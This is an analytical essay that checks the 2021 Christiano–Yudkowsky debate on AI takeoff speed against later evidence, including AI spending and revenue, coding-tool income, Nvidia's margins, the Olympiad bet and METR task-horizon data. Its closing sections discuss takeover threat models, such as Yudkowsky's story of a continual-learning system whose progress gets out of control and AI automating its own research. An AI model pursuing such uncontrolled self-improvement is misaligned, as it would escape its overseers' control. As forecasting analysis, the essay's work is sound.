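In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions eventually, mostly in the hope of future profit, and thought revenue would probably reach trillions too. Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model.

Spending has moved a long way in that direction. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more on buildings and equipment than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) raised their planned spending again in July. These figures are fairly reliable because the companies announced them, but they include warehouses and other things that have little to do with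 AI, and Christiano was talking about research rather than construction.

Revenue is smaller and harder to establish. OpenAI says its annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's income multiplied by twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the figure had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* cited unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. If both reports are right, revenue rose by as much as 75 percent in under seven weeks, which is hard to believe unless the two figures measure different things. For Anthropic, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relies on a single source.

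Together, these reports put the two companies' revenue at between $105 billion and $135 billion a year. That is less than trillions, so the situation Yudkowsky thought his model prohibited has not fully arrived. Fifteen minutes after he said this, however, he suggested that a weaker condition should be enough for Christiano's forecast, namely that AGI technology become as common as computers and that many competing companies invest "mere hundreds of billions" in it. Companies are now investing that much, but it is uncertain whether the money is going into AGI technology, by which he meant whatever would end the world if somebody scaled it far enough.

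Christiano had also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Growth of 77 percent is fast, but it gives competitors far more time to respond than such a jump would.

Other figures fit Christiano's forecast less well. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week after the debate, he guessed that hardware and software would make up 10 to 20 percent of GDP by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. The $725 billion is a little over 2 percent of American output and less than 1 percent of the world's. Adding the rest of the chip and software industries would raise the share, but probably not to 10 percent of world output. If AI took over its own improvement next month, the industry would be a much smaller share of the economy than Christiano expected.

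Most of the economy is also absorbing AI slowly, as Yudkowsky predicted. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. World output is still growing at roughly 3 percent a year, so nobody can yet test the forecast of a four-year doubling.

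Christiano expected speculation to push up the value of AI companies. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant higher than Tesla or Bitcoin, and pointed out that both had soared without much effect on houses or steel. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than either Tesla or Bitcoin was worth in 2021.

### Income from coding tools

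Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before the end. Yudkowsky said he might bet against Christiano's particular curve for Codex if he could take "literally anything else".

He would probably have won it. A product that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled its income every year would earn $320 million in 2026. GitHub Copilot, which first ran on Codex, had passed that figure by July 2024, when Microsoft's chief executive said it was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its public release. To grow from $10 million to $1 billion in four years, income has to slightly more than triple each year.

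Claude Code's first six months look like the sort of jump Yudkowsky would have bet on. He had named Codex as a product whose income might rise sharply because regulators mostly left it alone. *'It surprised us'* (Clubic, May 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage grew in early 2026 at an annual rate of about 80-fold, when it had planned for tenfold. At an 80-fold annual rate, revenue triples in about three months.

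But one company's income can jump without a similar jump in what AI can do. Programmers had used Copilot and several rivals for years before Claude Code, and they could switch quickly once they preferred another tool. Christiano had already expected new competitors to win big when they were improving faster than everyone else, but he bet that they would usually enter the market with a product slightly worse than the leading one.

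Better tools have also increased coding more than finished software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Yudkowsky had suspected that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much.

### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's clearest mistake so far was about Nvidia. He believed the company was selling its processors for about ten times what they cost to make, and that its lead would not last because Google and others could catch up. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, but called Nvidia's position "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs".

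Nvidia reported that its gross margin rose from about 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75 percent three years later. The price of a product that costs $1 to make therefore rose from about $2.90 to $4. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reports that $89 billion of the quarter's revenue came from data centres. Christiano had also offered to compare Nvidia's shares with those of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. Between the debate and October 2025, Nvidia's market value rose about ninefold and TSMC's about 2.5-fold.

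Christiano spoke of an "eventual" move away from Nvidia, so he could still be right. But his gradualism depends on rivals copying whatever is profitable, and they have not managed to do so in one of the most profitable parts of the industry. This weakens his argument about competition more than his argument about precursors, because Nvidia improved its chips from one generation to the next and other companies sold chips that did similar work. A company can keep a commercial lead for years even if others could always nearly match its products.

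### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast that they could check by a fixed date. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022. An AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad had to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8, so a gold medal would double the weight of Yudkowsky's forecasts relative to Christiano's, a gain of one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. Christiano later agreed that onlookers need not take the doubling literally, because neither man had thought very hard about the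 question.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. As Willison recounts, people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

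In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit, reading the problems in ordinary English. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified only Google's result, because OpenAI had not entered and had tested its model independently. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

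The results were also consistent with a second forecast by Christiano, which gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth. Neither model solved it in 2025. DeepMind's systems solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under Christiano's rules the third counted as the hardest that year, and the systems did not solve it.

Before the result, Christiano had said that losing would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He also warned that a loss would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before.

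Yudkowsky won the bet, but AI's path to gold looks more like Christiano's account of progress. A system came within one point of gold a year earlier, and systems from two rival companies then solved the same five problems at the same contest. The methods changed more abruptly than the results. DeepMind had built its 2024 systems specially for mathematics, whereas OpenAI claimed, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its 2025 model was not specific to the Olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques.

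### A jump that shrank

In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a sudden jump. EfficientZero, a program from a small group of academics, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million. Yudkowsky told Christiano that this, if true, amounted to "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time.

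As Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the jump, it came to look much smaller. Dividing MuZero's 200 million frames by EfficientZero's frame count was misleading, because MuZero had learned to play better with those frames. Gwern estimated that an efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, which made another fourfold gain unremarkable. DeepMind also had similar results, and had apparently not cared much about this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

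Christiano argued that he should get some credit whenever something boring happens. Suppose he gives a 90 percent chance to ordinary progress in some field over the next year, and Yudkowsky gives it 80 percent. Each ordinary year multiplies the odds in favour of Christiano's view by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, so six of them roughly double the odds. A surprising year halves them, since Yudkowsky gave it 20 percent and Christiano only 10. People remember the surprising year far more easily than the six ordinary ones, which gives those who expect jumps an unfair advantage in conversation.

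Several of Christiano's forecasts for 2024 turned out to be boring in this sense. He expected good real-time machine translation, which OpenAI demonstrated that May. He gave Tesla only a one-in-three chance of full self-driving, and at the end of the year its customers still had to supervise their cars.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's measurements give the longest continuous record of how AI's ability to carry out whole tasks has grown. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has AI systems attempt them and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

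1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. If H is four hours and b is 1, the system completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The AI may take far less time than a person.

| System | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
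|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). In March, METR corrected an error in its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months, which is roughly eightfold growth a year.

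Progress has accelerated, as Christiano expected, and the steps between models are fairly regular. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. At the fastest of METR's three rates, its horizon should have been about 1.8 times as long as Opus 4.5's. It was 2.3 times as long, or up to 2.8 times allowing for the correction in March, so Opus 4.6 was between one and two months ahead of the trend. A model a full year ahead would have had a horizon 17 times as long as the trend predicted. Epoch AI's combined benchmark index also shows faster growth without a large jump, although scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly.

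METR's series becomes unreliable where a jump would be most interesting. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so a very capable system succeeds at nearly every task, and the results give little information about where it would start to fail.

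If METR estimated the horizon from only ten sixteen-hour tasks, with b at 1, a system that solved six would have an estimated horizon of 24 hours. Solving seven would raise the estimate to 37 hours, and solving eight would raise it to 64. One lucky success could raise the estimate as much as four or five months of progress would at the average rate since 2019. The true horizon of Mythos Preview could therefore be close to the trend or far above it. METR would need much longer tasks to find out, and each takes skilled people days or weeks to complete.

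The horizon is also an average over many tasks, so like other performance curves it could miss a sudden gain in one dangerous ability.

### The odd prototype

If a future dangerous AI descends from today's language models, large precursors to it already exist. But Yudkowsky never accepted that it had to come from the part of the field that makes money. He told Christiano that, under his view, it would not be very surprising to see a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody had used much because its earlier versions weren't useful.

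In November 2021 he explained this by imagining an investor who wants faster animals and copies those that already run or fly fast, such as cheetahs. For millions of years the investor has no reason to copy humans, who are slow. Humans become the fastest animals only near the end, once they have enough general intelligence to build cars. An AI with the right sort of intelligence might likewise be a poor product almost until it was dangerous, while investors funded systems that already performed well.

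Christiano replied that the system doesn't need to be good at running. Long before it takes over the world, it would be valuable for helping people design better machines, especially better AI. The work that Claude and OpenAI's models now do in AI research supports his view if they belong on the same branch as the dangerous system. If language models are instead the cheetahs, their success isn't evidence about a neglected branch.

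But an outsider would have a serious disadvantage in hardware. Christiano guessed that a year of software progress was worth about a doubling of hardware. On that estimate, a group with a hundredth of a leading company's processors would need software almost seven years ahead to match it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the group would still need a lead of about four years.

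In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger raised a difficulty with any argument of this kind. An undiscovered algorithm might be able to reason about science as well as a person does without much compute. Whether one exists is a fact about the physical world, and the usually modest effects of past innovations can't rule it out. They can only suggest that somebody is less likely to find it before the large companies do.

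In November 2021, Yudkowsky said that a small team could still overtake the largest AI developers in principle, but that he no longer mainly expected this, because the most interesting recent results had come from people who spent a lot on compute. Most of the important advances since then, including reasoning models, have also come from well-funded companies, and rivals produced their own versions within months.

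### What would count against Yudkowsky

Christiano said that important AI applications arising from clever insights in fields where few people are working would count against his view, and that close to transformative AI even one would seriously challenge it. Yudkowsky found it harder to name comparable evidence against his own view, because he thought the future was mostly unpredictable. He also expected the economy to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, so he too would predict another ordinary year.

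The gradual automation of AI research is a better test. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky thought this would come after the end of the world and "hence doesn't happen". AI companies are still some way from that, since Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. If AI does nearly all AI research at several companies for two years, while progress speeds up gradually and no company pulls far ahead, Yudkowsky could still argue that the systems lacked the core of generality, but he would find it hard to maintain that the step from mediocre to great self-improvement takes a month.

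Yudkowsky's stories about missing parts also suggest a test. In the version he was drafting in November 2021, a Google team publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement. Another project adapts it so that a system can keep learning as it runs, which had not worked before, and events then get out of control. Today's models still store almost nothing permanently from their work. If a developer gives a leading model lasting memory and continual learning, and it improves only about as much as models usually do between generations, his best-described candidate for a missing part will have failed. He could propose another, since he never claimed that continual learning was the only one. The result would count against him only if he had said beforehand which additions he expected to make a large difference, but he has always been reluctant to publish ideas about how to build AGI.
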